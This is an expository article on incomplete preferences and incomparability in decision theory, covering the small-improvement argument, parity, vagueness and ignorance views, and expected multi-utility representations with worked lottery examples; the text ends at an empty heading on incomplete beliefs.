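# Incomplete Preferences and Incomparability in Decision Theory, and How to Elicit Them

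## What it means for preferences to be incomplete

Decision theory is the study of how the preferences, beliefs and choices of an agent, usually a single person, ought to fit together. An agent prefers one option to another if they regard it as better, or more worth choosing. The standard assumption is that, for any two options, an agent either prefers one or finds them exactly equal. An agent's preferences are incomplete if, for at least one pair of options, the agent neither prefers one nor finds them equal. The usual examples are choices between careers, medical treatments or public policies.

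### One relation, four cases

An agent weakly prefers A to B, written A ≽ B, when the agent finds A at least as good as B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) derives strict preference and indifference from this relation. The agent strictly prefers A to B, written A ≻ B, when A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not. The agent is indifferent, written A ~ B, when both hold. When neither holds, the two options are incomparable for that agent, which some authors call a preferential gap.

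| | B ≽ A holds | B ≽ A fails |
|---|---|---|
| **A ≽ B holds** | indifference | strict preference for A |
| **A ≽ B fails** | strict preference for B | incomparability |

Completeness is the axiom that, for any two options A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A, so the bottom right cell of the table, where neither holds, is empty. Transitivity is the axiom that if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. A ranking can be transitive without being complete. Suppose someone cares only about rent and commuting time, and ranks one flat above another only when it is at least as good on both and better on one. Her ranking is transitive but incomplete, because a cheap flat far from work and an expensive one nearby are incomparable.

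Completeness matters to theorists partly because it lets them represent preferences with numbers. For a finite set of options, a utility function that gives higher numbers to better options exists exactly when the ranking is both complete and transitive. Completeness is necessary because, of any two real numbers, one is at least as large as the other. Once each flat has a single score, the scores rank every pair of flats, including pairs the person herself did not rank.

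The completeness axiom is more plausible for some options than for others. Investment portfolios resemble one another, and an investor might well rank them all. It is much less clear that anyone should be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) distinguishes three kinds of gap in a person's preferences: those that can close in only one way, because observation or reflection would uncover an existing ranking; those that the person could close in several ways; and those that nothing will close. Its example of the last kind is a person who cannot say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. Many gaps are harmless. For example, someone who knows that she likes A best of five objects has no need to rank the other four.

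### Lotteries and the expected utility theorem

Most choices involve risk, and the standard theory handles risk by ranking lotteries. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with their probabilities, and those outcomes may themselves be lotteries. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who set out the theory in 1944, used lotteries to measure how strongly an agent prefers one thing to another.

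Suppose a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We can't tell from this order alone whether she finds Bangkok nearly as good as Cardiff or barely better than Amsterdam. We can find out by offering her a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam and varying the chance of Cardiff until she is indifferent between the lottery and a sure trip to Bangkok. If she is indifferent when that chance is 3/4, Bangkok has a utility of 3/4 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1. The lottery's expected utility, the sum of each prize's utility times its probability, is 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4, the same as Bangkok's.

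This procedure assumes that the traveller values lotteries by their expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that preferences justify this assumption if they satisfy four axioms, the first two of which are completeness and transitivity. The third, continuity, requires that if C ≽ B ≽ A, the agent is indifferent between B and some lottery between A and C. The fourth, independence, requires that if B ≽ A, then for any C, a lottery that yields B with probability p and otherwise C is at least as good as one that yields A with probability p and otherwise C. A traveller who prefers Bangkok to Amsterdam should therefore prefer a coin toss between Bangkok and Cardiff to a coin toss between Amsterdam and Cardiff. Independence has famous counterexamples of its own, but they do not depend on completeness.

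According to the expected utility theorem, an agent's ranking of lotteries satisfies all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u on outcomes such that the agent ranks lotteries by their expected utility. The function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit, so any other function that represents the same ranking this way has the form a·u + b, with a positive. If Amsterdam scores 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok must score 4. The agent need not calculate anything, and the theorem gives no way to compare one person's utilities with another's.

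Without completeness, Bangkok may have no definite place on the traveller's holiday scale. Suppose she finds a 60 per cent chance of Cardiff clearly worse than Bangkok and a 90 per cent chance clearly better, but cannot compare Bangkok with any chance in between. Then no probability makes her indifferent. Her ranking also violates the continuity axiom as stated above, which requires a point of indifference, so a theorist who drops completeness has to restate continuity too.

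Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a counterpart to von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory that does not assume completeness. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021) state his continuity condition in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*. If a mixture of x and y is strictly better than z however small the share of x, then z is not strictly better than y. The condition rules out a sudden reversal when the share of x reaches zero, but it does not require y and z to be comparable. Later theories often replace the single utility function with a set of them, and rank one option above another only when every function in the set ranks them that way.

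### The small-improvement test

Incomparability and indifference are easy to confuse, because in both cases the agent favours neither option. A standard way to tell them apart is to improve one option slightly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* illustrates this with Joseph Raz's example of a person who could succeed as either a lawyer or a clarinettist and thinks neither career better than the other. If the legal career came with a small pay rise, she would prefer it to law without the rise, but she might still not prefer it to music, as she would if she were indifferent between the two careers.

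If so, she was not indifferent between the two careers. Let L be the legal career, L⁺ the same career with the rise, and M the musical career. Suppose for contradiction that she is indifferent between L and M (L ~ M).

1. She strictly prefers the rise, so L⁺ ≽ L. Indifference gives L ≽ M. By transitivity, L⁺ ≽ M.
2. Suppose that M ≽ L⁺ as well. Indifference also gives L ≽ M, so by transitivity L ≽ L⁺. But she strictly prefers L⁺ to L, which rules this out.
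3. So L⁺ ≽ M holds and M ≽ L⁺ does not, which means that she strictly prefers L⁺ to M.

If she were exactly indifferent between L and M, any improvement to one of them, however small, would therefore make her prefer it. The rise did not, and she had no strict preference between L and M, so the only case left in the table is incomparability. The philosophy index PhilPapers credits arguments of this kind to Ronald de Sousa in 1974 and to Raz and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong in 1985.

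The same idea can serve as a definition. *Comparative Incompleteness* (Karni and Vierø, 2020) starts from strict preference alone, so "neither is strictly better" covers both indifference and incomparability. The paper distinguishes the two by using third options. Two options are indifferent when exactly the same things are strictly better than each of them, and noncomparable when neither is strictly better and the sets of things strictly better than each differ. In the example of the lawyer's pay rise, L⁺ is better than L but not better than M, so L and M are noncomparable.

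The test works in only one direction. If a rise does make the person prefer law, she may have been indifferent before, or she may have found the careers incomparable and received a rise large enough to make law preferable. The improvement therefore has to be small, because we would learn very little from her preferring law once its salary had been trebled.

The test also assumes that indifference is transitive, which looks doubtful in a well-known example. A man who likes his coffee unsweetened is given a row of cups, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. He can taste a difference of forty grains but not of twenty, so he prefers the cup with no sugar to the cup with forty grains, but says he is indifferent between either of them and the cup with twenty. Because the unsweetened cup is an improvement on the forty-grain cup and he still doesn't prefer it to the twenty-grain cup, the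 test implies that the twenty-grain and forty-grain cups are incomparable for him, when he simply can't taste the difference between them. The careers example suits the test better because a pay rise is easy to notice, though philosophers still disagree over whether vagueness or ignorance might explain her answers instead.

### Two doubts about completeness

Von Neumann and Morgenstern had reservations about their own completeness axiom. In a passage that McCarthy and colleagues quote, they wrote that it was "very dubious" whether treating the axiom as valid was appropriate or even convenient. Elsewhere they allowed that it might be more realistic to allow for people who can say neither which of two things they prefer nor that the two are equally desirable. Their doubt is mainly about whether the axiom describes people accurately, since people do not seem to have a ranking for every pair.

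Karni and Vierø give a medical example. A patient can choose between a treatment that offers twenty more years of life at 70 per cent quality and one that offers fifteen years at 90 per cent. Multiplying years by quality gives 14 for the first and 13.5 for the second, so the first scores slightly higher. But the patient may not accept that years and quality trade off at this rate, or at any fixed rate, and then the scores do not determine which treatment she prefers.

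Aumann thought that completeness, like the other axioms, was inaccurate as a description of real life. But he found completeness, unlike the others, "hard to accept" even as a standard for how a rational person should be. This normative doubt is more serious for decision theory than the descriptive one. When people violate the axiom, a theorist can reply that they are muddled and would do better to follow it. That reply fails if a perfectly clear-headed person could leave two options unranked.

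Many philosophers hold that a person can rationally have no view about how two options compare, because rationality governs the judgements she actually makes and does not oblige her to make one about every pair. If she prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, her judgements clash, but if she has no view about A and B, she has made no judgement about them that could clash with anything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most decision theorists follow Richard Jeffrey in also requiring that it be possible to fill the gaps in her preferences without violating transitivity or any other rational condition, which rules out some patterns of gaps.

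Lack of information is another reason preferences may be incomplete. In *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2009) consider an official who must set environmental policy but hasn't yet worked out what she prefers. She deliberates in order to reach a well-defined ranking, so it would be odd to assume that she starts with one. They have some sympathy for the view that it is more rational to express no preference than to pretend to know. But they also give the best argument on the other side, which is that she will eventually have to decide. A theory that records only her well-founded preferences might have little to do with what she does.

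### Preference as judgement and preference as choice

Whether people ever violate completeness depends on what a preference is. On one view, a preference is a state of mind, a judgement that one option is better than another, which helps explain what the person chooses. On the other view, called revealed preference, preferring A to B is nothing more than choosing A, or being disposed to choose it, when B is also on offer. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice and doing without mental states. Most economists have not gone that far, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and most philosophers take the mental view, although revealed preference still has defenders.

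If preference is defined as choice and the agent has to choose, her preferences are automatically complete. Suppose the would-be musician must choose between L and M. Whichever she takes, the observer records that she weakly prefers it. Repeating this for every pair gives a recorded preference for every pair, which is all that completeness requires. The record is the same whether she strongly favoured the option, was indifferent and tossed a coin, or found the two incomparable and took one because she had to. Gilboa and colleagues call completeness "almost a truism" on this reading. They add that it still has some content, because it implies that the agent will choose the same way again under the same conditions. However, no single choice between two options can refute it.

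A few more questions help only partly. Suppose that she chooses M over L and then also chooses M over L⁺. She was probably not indifferent between M and L, since an indifferent person would have taken the pay rise. But her choices are as consistent with a preference for music as with incomparability. Suppose she is then offered M⁺, a music career improved by, say, a better orchestra. If music and law are incomparable for her and she chooses arbitrarily, she may well take L over M⁺. The observer, who treats every choice as a preference, now has M ≽ L⁺, L⁺ ≻ L, L ≽ M⁺ and M⁺ ≻ M. These form a cycle, which violates transitivity. Her own judgements contain no cycle, because she never thought M at least as good as L⁺ or L at least as good as M⁺.

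A forced choice hides incomparability without removing it. In the record, incomparability may look like a firm preference, a change of mind between occasions, or a failure of transitivity that a careless reader would attribute to confusion. This is the basic problem of elicitation, which means inferring preferences from answers, choices or prices. Gilboa and colleagues respond by giving the agent two rankings, an incomplete one for the preferences she could convince others were right, and a complete one for the choices that nobody could convince her were wrong. They compare the first to a criminal court, which can leave guilt in doubt but must still give a verdict, and so acquits by default. Someone who saw only the acquittals could not tell which defendants had proved their innocence.

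## Whether hard comparisons are incomparable, on a par, vague or unknown

The lawyer's pay rise tests one person's preferences. Philosophers also use such cases to argue about value, meaning which career would be better for her, whatever she prefers. De Sousa aimed his 1974 version at the completeness axiom for preferences, as Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl point out in *The case for comparability* (2022). The idea is older than that. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is a hint of it in Leonard Savage's work of 1954 and a full version in a 1958 paper by Duncan Luce, who credited it to Howard Raiffa. Raz later applied the argument to value, and Sinnott-Armstrong to the strength of moral requirements.

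### The argument as applied to value

Chang (2002) gives the usual form of the argument in *The Possibility of Parity*. As before, L is law, L⁺ is law with the pay rise, and M is music. "Better" means "better as a career" throughout.

1. L is neither better nor worse than M.
2. L⁺ is better than L.
3. L⁺ is not better than M.
4. If L and M were equally good, anything better than L would also be better than M.
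5. If two things are comparable, either one is better or they are equally good.

Premises 2, 3 and 4 together imply that L and M are not equally good. Premise 1 rules out the other two possibilities, so none of the three relations holds. Premise 5, which Chang calls the Trichotomy Thesis, then implies that L and M are incomparable. Most of the dispute concerns premises 1, 3 and 5.

Raz accepts all five and concludes that no comparison between the careers holds. According to Boot (2008), Raz thinks reason cannot guide a choice between such options. He still thinks she is justified in taking either career, because there are good reasons for each, so her choice is not irrational.

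Raz also has an argument that does not depend on small improvements. Suppose someone offers you a large sum to leave your spouse for a month. You would probably be indignant, and Raz explains this by saying that refusing to weigh companionship against money is part of being a companion. He thinks someone who takes the money has only shut herself out of a certain kind of relationship. If companionship were worth more than the money, she would also be acting against reason, so he does not claim that it is. Chang objects that this makes incomparability depend on which social conventions a person takes part in. Even if Raz is right about money and marriage, his argument does not extend to the choice between careers in law and music, since nobody has to refuse to compare careers in order to have one.

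### Parity and the chaining argument

Chang accepts the first four premises and rejects the fifth. In her view, "better", "worse" and "equally good" leave out a fourth way two things can compare, which she calls being on a par. She calls two things "incomparable" only when no positive relation holds between them. In decision theory, options on a par still count as incomparable, because neither is at least as good as the other.

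Her chaining argument is meant to show that some of these pairs are comparable. Suppose that Mozart is neither more creative than Michelangelo, nor less creative, nor equally creative. Now imagine a line of sculptors that begins with Michelangelo, each slightly worse than the last in a single respect, and ends with a very bad sculptor whom Chang names Talentlessi. Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, so they are comparable. Chang assumes that if two very different things are comparable, a small change to one of them in a single respect cannot make them incomparable. Applied step by step back up the line, this principle implies that Mozart is comparable with every sculptor on it, including Michelangelo. Since none of the three usual relations holds between Mozart and Michelangelo, some fourth relation must hold.

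*Parity and Comparability* objects that this principle begs the question. Anyone who thinks Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi but not with Michelangelo already believes that comparability with Mozart ends somewhere between Talentlessi and Michelangelo, and the principle denies this.

Chang herself restricts the principle. If we cannot weigh one person's welfare against another's, and call one state of affairs better only if someone gains and nobody loses, then a state in which you have 10 and I have 9 is incomparable with one in which you have 9 and I have 10. If your 9 rises to 10, the second state becomes better, so one small change makes an incomparable pair comparable. The flat-hunter who ranks only by rent and commuting time uses the same kind of rule. Chang therefore applies the principle only where we can balance the different respects against one another, and says that we must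 decide case by case where that is. But whether anyone can balance musical against sculptural creativity is very close to the disputed question of whether the two can be compared.

Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects instead that the chaining argument looks convincing only because "comparable" is vague. The argument has the same structure as the paradox of the heap. Taking one grain from a heap of sand seems always to leave a heap, yet if we accept this at every step, we end up calling a single grain a heap. Chang replies that vague words apply in degrees, whereas two things are either comparable or not, but Elson argues that this defence fails.

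### Vagueness

Broome, in *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, argues that hard comparisons are vague in the way baldness is. Some people are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs would not settle the matter. Broome uses a theory called supervaluation, on which a vague word has many acceptable precise meanings, or sharpenings, and a statement is definitely true if it is true on every sharpening. Every sharpening of "better career" ranks law and music somehow, but some put law first and others put music first.

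On any sharpening that makes one career better, premise 1 is false. On any sharpening that makes the careers equally good, the pay rise makes law better, so premise 3 is false. It is therefore definitely true that one of the two premises is false, although there is no fact about which.

Two objections to the small-improvement argument depend on how "not better" is read. It might mean only "not definitely better". All the premises can then be true of a vague case, but they show only that none of the three relations definitely holds, which Broome would accept. Espinoza (2008), in *The small improvement argument*, objects along these lines that the argument fails to distinguish incomparability from indeterminacy. If "not better" instead means "definitely not better", the conclusion is as strong as Raz needs, but we can no longer be sure of the premises, because the comparisons in them may be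 indeterminate. Johan Gustafsson's objection is closer to this one, and he rejects Espinoza's.

These objections show at most that the argument does not prove incomparability. Broome once argued that there is none, at least where "better" is vague. He relied on his collapsing principle, which says that if X is definitely not better than Y, but it is not definite that Y is not better than X, then Y is definitely better than X.

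Suppose that as the legal salary rises dollar by dollar, law goes from definitely worse than music to definitely better, with a zone in between where it is definitely neither better, nor worse, nor equally good. Because "better" is vague, the zone's upper edge is blurred. At a salary within the blur, music is definitely not better than law, but it is unsettled whether law is better than music. The collapsing principle then implies that law is definitely better, which contradicts the assumption that this is unsettled. So if the principle is true, the zone cannot have a blurred edge, and it cannot exist if "better" is vague.

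*Does the Collapsing Principle Rule Out Borderline Cases?* (Gustafsson, 2018) gives a counterexample to the principle. Two prospective cavaliers, A and B, are alike in every relevant respect, except that A is clearly not bald and B is borderline bald. Baldness counts against a cavalier, so B is certainly not better than A. Whether A is better than B depends on whether B is bald, which is indeterminate. The principle nevertheless implies that A is definitely better.

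An example from Elson, rather than this one, convinced Broome that the principle is not true in every case, but he still thinks it may hold in ordinary cases. Herlitz and Andersson (2018), in *A more plausible collapsing principle*, defend a weaker version, on which Y is definitely either better than X or equally good. The cavaliers example does not refute this version, since A is better if B is bald and equally good if he is not. The weaker version would still rule out the zone, but Broome sees no independent reason to believe it. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Incommensurability and vagueness*, doubts that vagueness excludes incomparability and builds a formal model that allows both.

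The vagueness view does not need the principle, as Elson argues in *Incommensurability as Vagueness*. Broome's newer argument is that hard comparisons come in degrees. As the salary in law rises, the comparison seems to tilt steadily towards law even before law is definitely better. Vagueness explains the tilt, because each rise makes law better on more sharpenings. If the careers are incomparable throughout some range of salaries, law stands in the same relation to music at every salary in that range, and the tilt needs another explanation. Broome presents this as evidence against incomparability but admits that it is inconclusive.

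Chang argues that hard comparisons are not borderline cases of vagueness, because an arbitrary answer seems acceptable in a borderline case but not in a hard comparison. If Jack must put Herbert, who is borderline bald, in either the "bald" pile or the "not bald" pile, and nothing depends on the result, he may as well toss a coin. If Jill puts Herbert in the other pile, they do not really disagree. But if Jack has to say whether Mozart is more creative than Michelangelo, a coin toss seems inappropriate, and if Jill gives the opposite answer, they have something to argue about.

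One reply is that people may go on arguing about "more creative" or "morally better" because they care how we use such words, even where the words are vague. Chang answers that every existing theory of vagueness lets us settle borderline cases by stipulation, so anyone who makes this reply needs a new theory. Her answer doesn't show that her opponents can't provide one.

### Ignorance

Perhaps one career is better, or the two are exactly equal, and we do not know which. On this epistemic reading, either premise 1 or premise 3 is false, and we have mistaken our uncertainty for knowledge that neither option is better.

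Chang's best reply concerns taste. You try a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea and find that neither tastes better to you. A slightly more fragrant cup of the tea would taste better than the first cup of tea, but still no better than the coffee. You don't seem to be ignorant of anything here, since the question is only how the drinks taste to you. The reply is much weaker for careers, because we don't have the same authority about which career is better. Chang's example of that kind is a hiring committee that studies the work of two philosophers, Aye and Bea, at length and concludes that neither has shown more talent. She says that the members have positive evidence for this conclusion and are not just undecided, but they could still be wrong despite their care and good evidence.

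She also has an argument that doesn't rely on any particular judgement. She assumes that one extra dollar of salary can never change law from being worse than music to being better.

1. As we raise the salary from a level at which law is worse to one at which it is better, there must be some salary at which it is neither. Otherwise a single dollar would have turned worse into better.
2. Suppose that at this salary the careers are equally good. Then law would be better with fifty cents more and worse with fifty cents less.
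3. Those two salaries are only a dollar apart, which contradicts the assumption. So the careers are not equally good at that salary either.

A defender of the epistemic reading will reject the assumption and say that one dollar does make the difference, though we cannot tell which. This sounds strange, but parity has a similar consequence. Unless the boundary is vague, some particular dollar must make law better than music rather than on a par with it.

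Dorr and colleagues reject incomparability on linguistic grounds. We seem entitled to infer from "Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's" that Kyle's is better. If the papers could be incomparable, the inference would be invalid, because neither would be as good as the other. The same pattern seems to hold for any adjective, including invented ones. They conclude that comparability is part of the logic of "more" and "as". Their view still allows hard comparisons to be vague or unknown. Someone who believes in incomparability has to explain the inference differently, perhaps by saying that speakers usually take comparability for granted.

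Dorr and colleagues also use the principle that anything good is better than anything that is not good, which implies that two incomparable careers must be either both good or both not good. Risberg and Carlsson (2024) reply to the arguments from this principle in *In defense of value incomparability*.

### Values and preferences come apart

None of this settles whether a person's preferences are complete. A committee member who has read neither Aye nor Bea may have no preference between them even if Aye is plainly the better philosopher, and someone may strongly prefer music to law although neither career is better. The epistemic reading is also less convincing when applied to preferences. A person can easily be wrong about which career is better, but if she has considered both and prefers neither, there may be no hidden preference for her to discover.

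Rabinowicz defines value in terms of preference. One thing is better than another if rationality requires us to prefer it. Two things are on a par if we may prefer either. A person can have four attitudes to a pair of options: she can prefer the first, prefer the second, be indifferent or have no preference. Rationality may permit any one or more of these attitudes, which gives 2⁴ − 1 = 15 possible value relations. On this account, two careers can be on a par even if everyone who compares them has an ordinary preference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gustafsson replies that if Chang's argument works for values, it also works for preferences, and we should then accept a fourth kind of preference.

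### What each diagnosis predicts

The four diagnoses predict behaviour only if we assume that people choose according to the values as they see them. Even then, all four allow the would-be musician to turn down both L and L⁺, so those choices do not show which diagnosis is correct. The exception is someone who does not know which career is better and goes by expected value. If law and music have exactly the same expected value for her, a small rise should make her switch to law.

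If the problem is ordinary ignorance, a committee that has read too little of Aye and Bea should reach a firm ranking as it reads more. Reading more will not produce one if the candidates are incomparable, on a par or a borderline case, or if one of them is better but nobody could ever find out which. That last version of the epistemic interpretation therefore makes the same prediction here as vagueness.

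Vagueness and ignorance should also have the same effect on choices as the legal salary rises. Someone who finds the comparison vague should become steadily more inclined towards law, and so should someone who doesn't know which career is better, because each rise makes it more likely that law is. If the careers are incomparable or on a par over some range of salaries, a person has no reason to become more inclined towards law within that range. The share of people choosing law would then level off there, although differences between people could easily hide the plateau.

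Incomparability and parity therefore make the same prediction about a single choice but can make different predictions about later ones. Chang holds that a person who faces options on a par can commit herself to one and so create a new reason to choose it. Someone who has committed herself to music should turn down the same legal career if the offer comes again. As Broome notes, Chang allows that people may also drift into an option without committing themselves. A person who drifts into music behaves just like someone who picks between incomparable careers, although Chang would call only the drifter's choice justified and Raz would call both justified.

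## Ranking by agreement among several utility functions

A theorist can represent a partial ranking without deciding why it has gaps. The standard model, expected multi-utility, uses a set of utility functions instead of one. The agent weakly prefers one lottery to another when the first has at least as high an expected utility under every function in the set. If the first has a higher expected utility under some functions and a lower one under others, the two lotteries are incomparable for her.

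Von Neumann and Morgenstern hinted at this when they wrote that dropping completeness would lead to a "many-dimensional vector concept of utility", but they did not develop the idea, and Aumann could not see how to do so. *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom* (Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, 2004) proves the theorem that makes it precise. Its model drops completeness but keeps transitivity, independence and a form of continuity. Other models also weaken independence to allow for the well-known counterexamples to it.

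### A sure $50 or a chance of $100

Suppose a game-show contestant can win $0, $50 or $100. She has two utility functions. Both assign a utility of 0 to $0 and 1 to $100, but one assigns 0.4 to $50 and the other assigns 0.6. The host offers her a choice between a sure $50 and a lottery that pays $100 with probability p and otherwise nothing. The lottery's expected utility is p under both functions, so how it ranks against the sure $50 under each function depends on how p compares with 0.4 and 0.6.

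| Chance of $100 | Better option if $50 is worth 0.4 | Better option if $50 is worth 0.6 | Her ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | sure $50 | sure $50 | prefers the $50 |
| 45% | lottery | sure $50 | incomparable |
| 50% | lottery | sure $50 | incomparable |
| 65% | lottery | lottery | prefers the lottery |

The $50 and the lottery are incomparable whenever p is strictly between 40 and 60 per cent. At exactly 40 per cent, they tie under the 0.4 function and the $50 is better under the 0.6 function, so she strictly prefers the $50. By the same reasoning, she strictly prefers the lottery at exactly 60 per cent.

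Her preferences pass the small-improvement test for incomparability. Raising the chance of $100 from 45 to 50 per cent makes the lottery better under both functions, but she still doesn't prefer it to the $50. She prefers the lottery only after a larger rise, say to 65 per cent.

Her preferences also satisfy independence. Suppose the host adds a coin toss that sends her home with nothing on tails, whichever option she picks. She is now comparing a 50 per cent chance of $50 with a 22.5 per cent chance of $100. This halves each expected utility, to 0.2 or 0.3 for the first option and 0.225 for the second, so the two functions still disagree.

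The model doesn't limit how far the functions can disagree. For example, someone might rank one lottery above another only if every utility function that increases with money agrees, a ranking economists call first-order stochastic dominance. If $0 has utility 0 and $100 has utility 1, the utility of $50 can be anything in between, so even a 99 per cent chance of $100 is incomparable to a sure $50. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (1995), in *A Representation of Partially Ordered Preferences*, use almost the same three-prize case to show that the usual continuity axiom is too strong when preferences are incomplete. That axiom would require some less-than-certain chance of $100 to be better than the $50.

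### Why the axioms lead to a set of functions

The theorem covers any finite set of prizes, and also some infinite ones, such as all sums of money from $0 to $100. It starts with a transitive ranking ≽ of lotteries in which every lottery is at least as good as itself. According to the theorem, the ranking satisfies independence and continuity if and only if there is a set U of continuous utility functions such that p ≽ q holds exactly when

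E_u[p] ≥ E_u[q] for each u in U,

where E_u[p] is the expected utility of lottery p under u. Continuity here means that if each lottery in one sequence is at least as good as its counterpart in another, and both sequences converge, the limit of the first is at least as good as the limit of the second. Unlike the continuity axiom of von Neumann and Morgenstern, this does not require a point of indifference.

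Checking that ranking by agreement satisfies the axioms is easy. The converse is harder, and Dubra and colleagues prove it using the differences between lotteries. The difference p − q is the list of changes in probability that turn q into p. Going from the 45 per cent lottery to the sure $50, for example, lowers the probability of $0 by 55 points, raises that of $50 by 100 points, and lowers that of $100 by 45. Nau (2006), in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, calls a change that leads to a weakly preferred lottery a "preferred direction". For a finite set of prizes, the argument is as follows.

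1. Only the direction of a change matters, not its size or starting point. Suppose r ≽ s, and p − q is λ times r − s for some positive λ. Then p + λs = q + λr, and dividing by 1 + λ turns each side into a mixture of two lotteries. Independence implies that mixing q with r is at least as good as mixing q with s in the same proportion. So mixing p with s is at least as good as mixing q with s. Independence and continuity together let us remove the shared s, which leaves p ≽ q.
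2. Two preferred directions add up to another one. If p ≽ q and r ≽ s, an even mixture of p and r is at least as good as one of q and r, which in turn is at least as good as one of q and s. The preferred directions therefore form a convex cone, a set that contains every sum and every positive multiple of its members.
3. Continuity ensures that the cone contains its own boundary.
4. A closed convex cone is an intersection of half-spaces. In other words, for any direction outside the cone, we can draw a flat surface through the cone's tip that leaves the whole cone on one side and that direction on the other.
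5. Each such surface assigns a number to every prize, and these numbers are a utility function. If the agent does not weakly prefer p to q, then p − q lies outside the cone, so some function gives p a lower expected utility than q while respecting all her weak preferences. The set of all functions that respect her weak preferences therefore represents her ranking.

We can draw the contestant's cone on a page. Let a be the change in the probability of $50 and b the change in the probability of $100. The direction (a, b) is preferred when 0.4a + b ≥ 0 and 0.6a + b ≥ 0. Each inequality holds on half of the page, and the two halves overlap in a wedge. Moving from the 45 per cent lottery to the sure $50 gives a = 1 and b = −0.45, so the sums are −0.05 and 0.15. Neither this direction nor its opposite is in the wedge, so the two options are incomparable. If her preferences were complete, the wedge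 would be a half-page and a single utility function would be enough.

Many different sets of functions represent the same ranking. Adding a function that gives $50 a utility of 0.5 would not change the ranking, because any comparison on which the 0.4 and 0.6 functions agree also holds for their average. Adding one that gives $50 a utility of 0.3 would change it, because the contestant would no longer prefer a sure $50 to a 35 per cent chance of $100. Dubra and colleagues show that two sets represent the same ranking exactly when they become the same set after we add all constant functions, then all non-negative weighted sums of the functions, and then the limits of those sums. With $0 fixed at 0 and $100 at 1, the range from 0.4 to 0.6 is therefore unique, but the number of functions is not, since two functions or infinitely many can represent the same ranking.

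Some versions of the theorem fail when there are too many possible prizes. Leonetti (2022), in *Expected Multi-Utility Representations of Preferences over Lotteries*, considers lotteries that each have finitely many possible prizes. He proves that a version of the theorem holds if the set of all prizes is countable, meaning that they could be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and fails if it is not. Dubra and colleagues can cover all sums from $0 to $100, an uncountable set, because their continuity axiom is stronger. McCarthy and colleagues found a similar divide in a more abstract setting.

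The proof relies mainly on Independence, which is more controversial without completeness because it can conflict with a plausible principle that Lederman (2023) calls Negative Dominance in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*.

### What the functions stand for

The mathematics does not specify what the utility functions represent. In *Revealed Convex Preference* (2026), they are the functions that the agent regards as plausible candidates for her own preferences. Leonetti takes them to be tastes that she might have in the future. Dubra and colleagues also consider groups, such as a coalition in which each member has a utility function and the coalition prefers an option only when no member objects. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) applies the model to social planning and says that an agent reserves judgement when her functions conflict.

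A defender of the vagueness view could use the same model by treating each utility function as one of Broome's sharpenings of "better". So if the model fits someone's preferences, that is no evidence that her options are incomparable rather than vaguely related.

If the functions are candidates for her true preferences, though, she could assign a probability to each and take the average. If she thought 0.4 and 0.6 equally likely to be the true utility of $50, she would value it at 0.5 and her ranking would be complete. To defend incompleteness, we have to say either that she has no such probabilities or that there is no true function for her to be uncertain about. The second answer seems better for preferences, since someone who has thought about $50 and still has no exact value for it may not be missing any fact.

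### Aumann's one-way function

Aumann's 1962 theory uses a single utility function. If the agent strictly prefers p to q, p must have the higher expected utility, and if she is indifferent between them, they must have the same expected utility. Neither converse has to hold. For the contestant, any function that gives $50 a utility strictly between 0.4 and 0.6 meets these conditions.

The main merit of such a function for making a choice, according to *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations* (Evren, 2012), is that the agent never strictly prefers another available lottery to the one with the highest expected utility. But we cannot recover her preferences from the function. Under the 0.5 function, a sure $50 is better than a 45 per cent chance of $100, although the contestant has no preference between them. The same function would also fit someone with complete preferences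 who values $50 at exactly 0.5, and someone whose utilities for $50 range from 0.3 to 0.7.

Aumann's argument that a one-way function exists fails when there are infinitely many prizes, according to Seidenfeld and colleagues, and in 1964 Aumann himself reported that one of the theorems in his original paper was false as stated. Dubra and colleagues show that their stronger continuity axiom guarantees a one-way function. They pick a sequence of functions from U that comes arbitrarily close to every member of U, scale each function down enough for the sum to converge, and add them up. This generalizes averaging 0.4 and 0.6 to get 0.5.

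The individual functions in U may not be one-way functions. The contestant strictly prefers a sure $50 to a 40 per cent chance of $100, but the two tie under the 0.4 function, so someone who maximised only that function might choose the gamble. Evren avoids this with a representation in which every function assigns a higher value to whichever option is strictly preferred. Under such a model, the contestant has no strict preference when the chance is exactly 40 per cent.

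Evren also shows that comparing options in pairs can permit a choice that is never the best in a larger menu. Suppose the contestant can choose between a sure $50, a 50 per cent chance of $100, and a mixed lottery with a 50 per cent chance of $50 and a 24 per cent chance of $100. She prefers neither of the other options to the mixed lottery, because it is better than the sure $50 under the 0.4 function (0.44 against 0.4) and better than the 50 per cent chance of $100 under the 0.6 function (0.54 against 0.5). But the mixed lottery is never the best of the three for any utility of $50 between 0.4 and 0.6. If she may toss a coin to decide between the other two, she gets a 50 per cent chance of $50 and a 25 per cent chance of $100, which is clearly better than the mixed lottery. When no coin is available, pairwise comparison still permits her to choose the mixed lottery, but a stricter rule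 that Evren discusses does not.

### Incomplete beliefs

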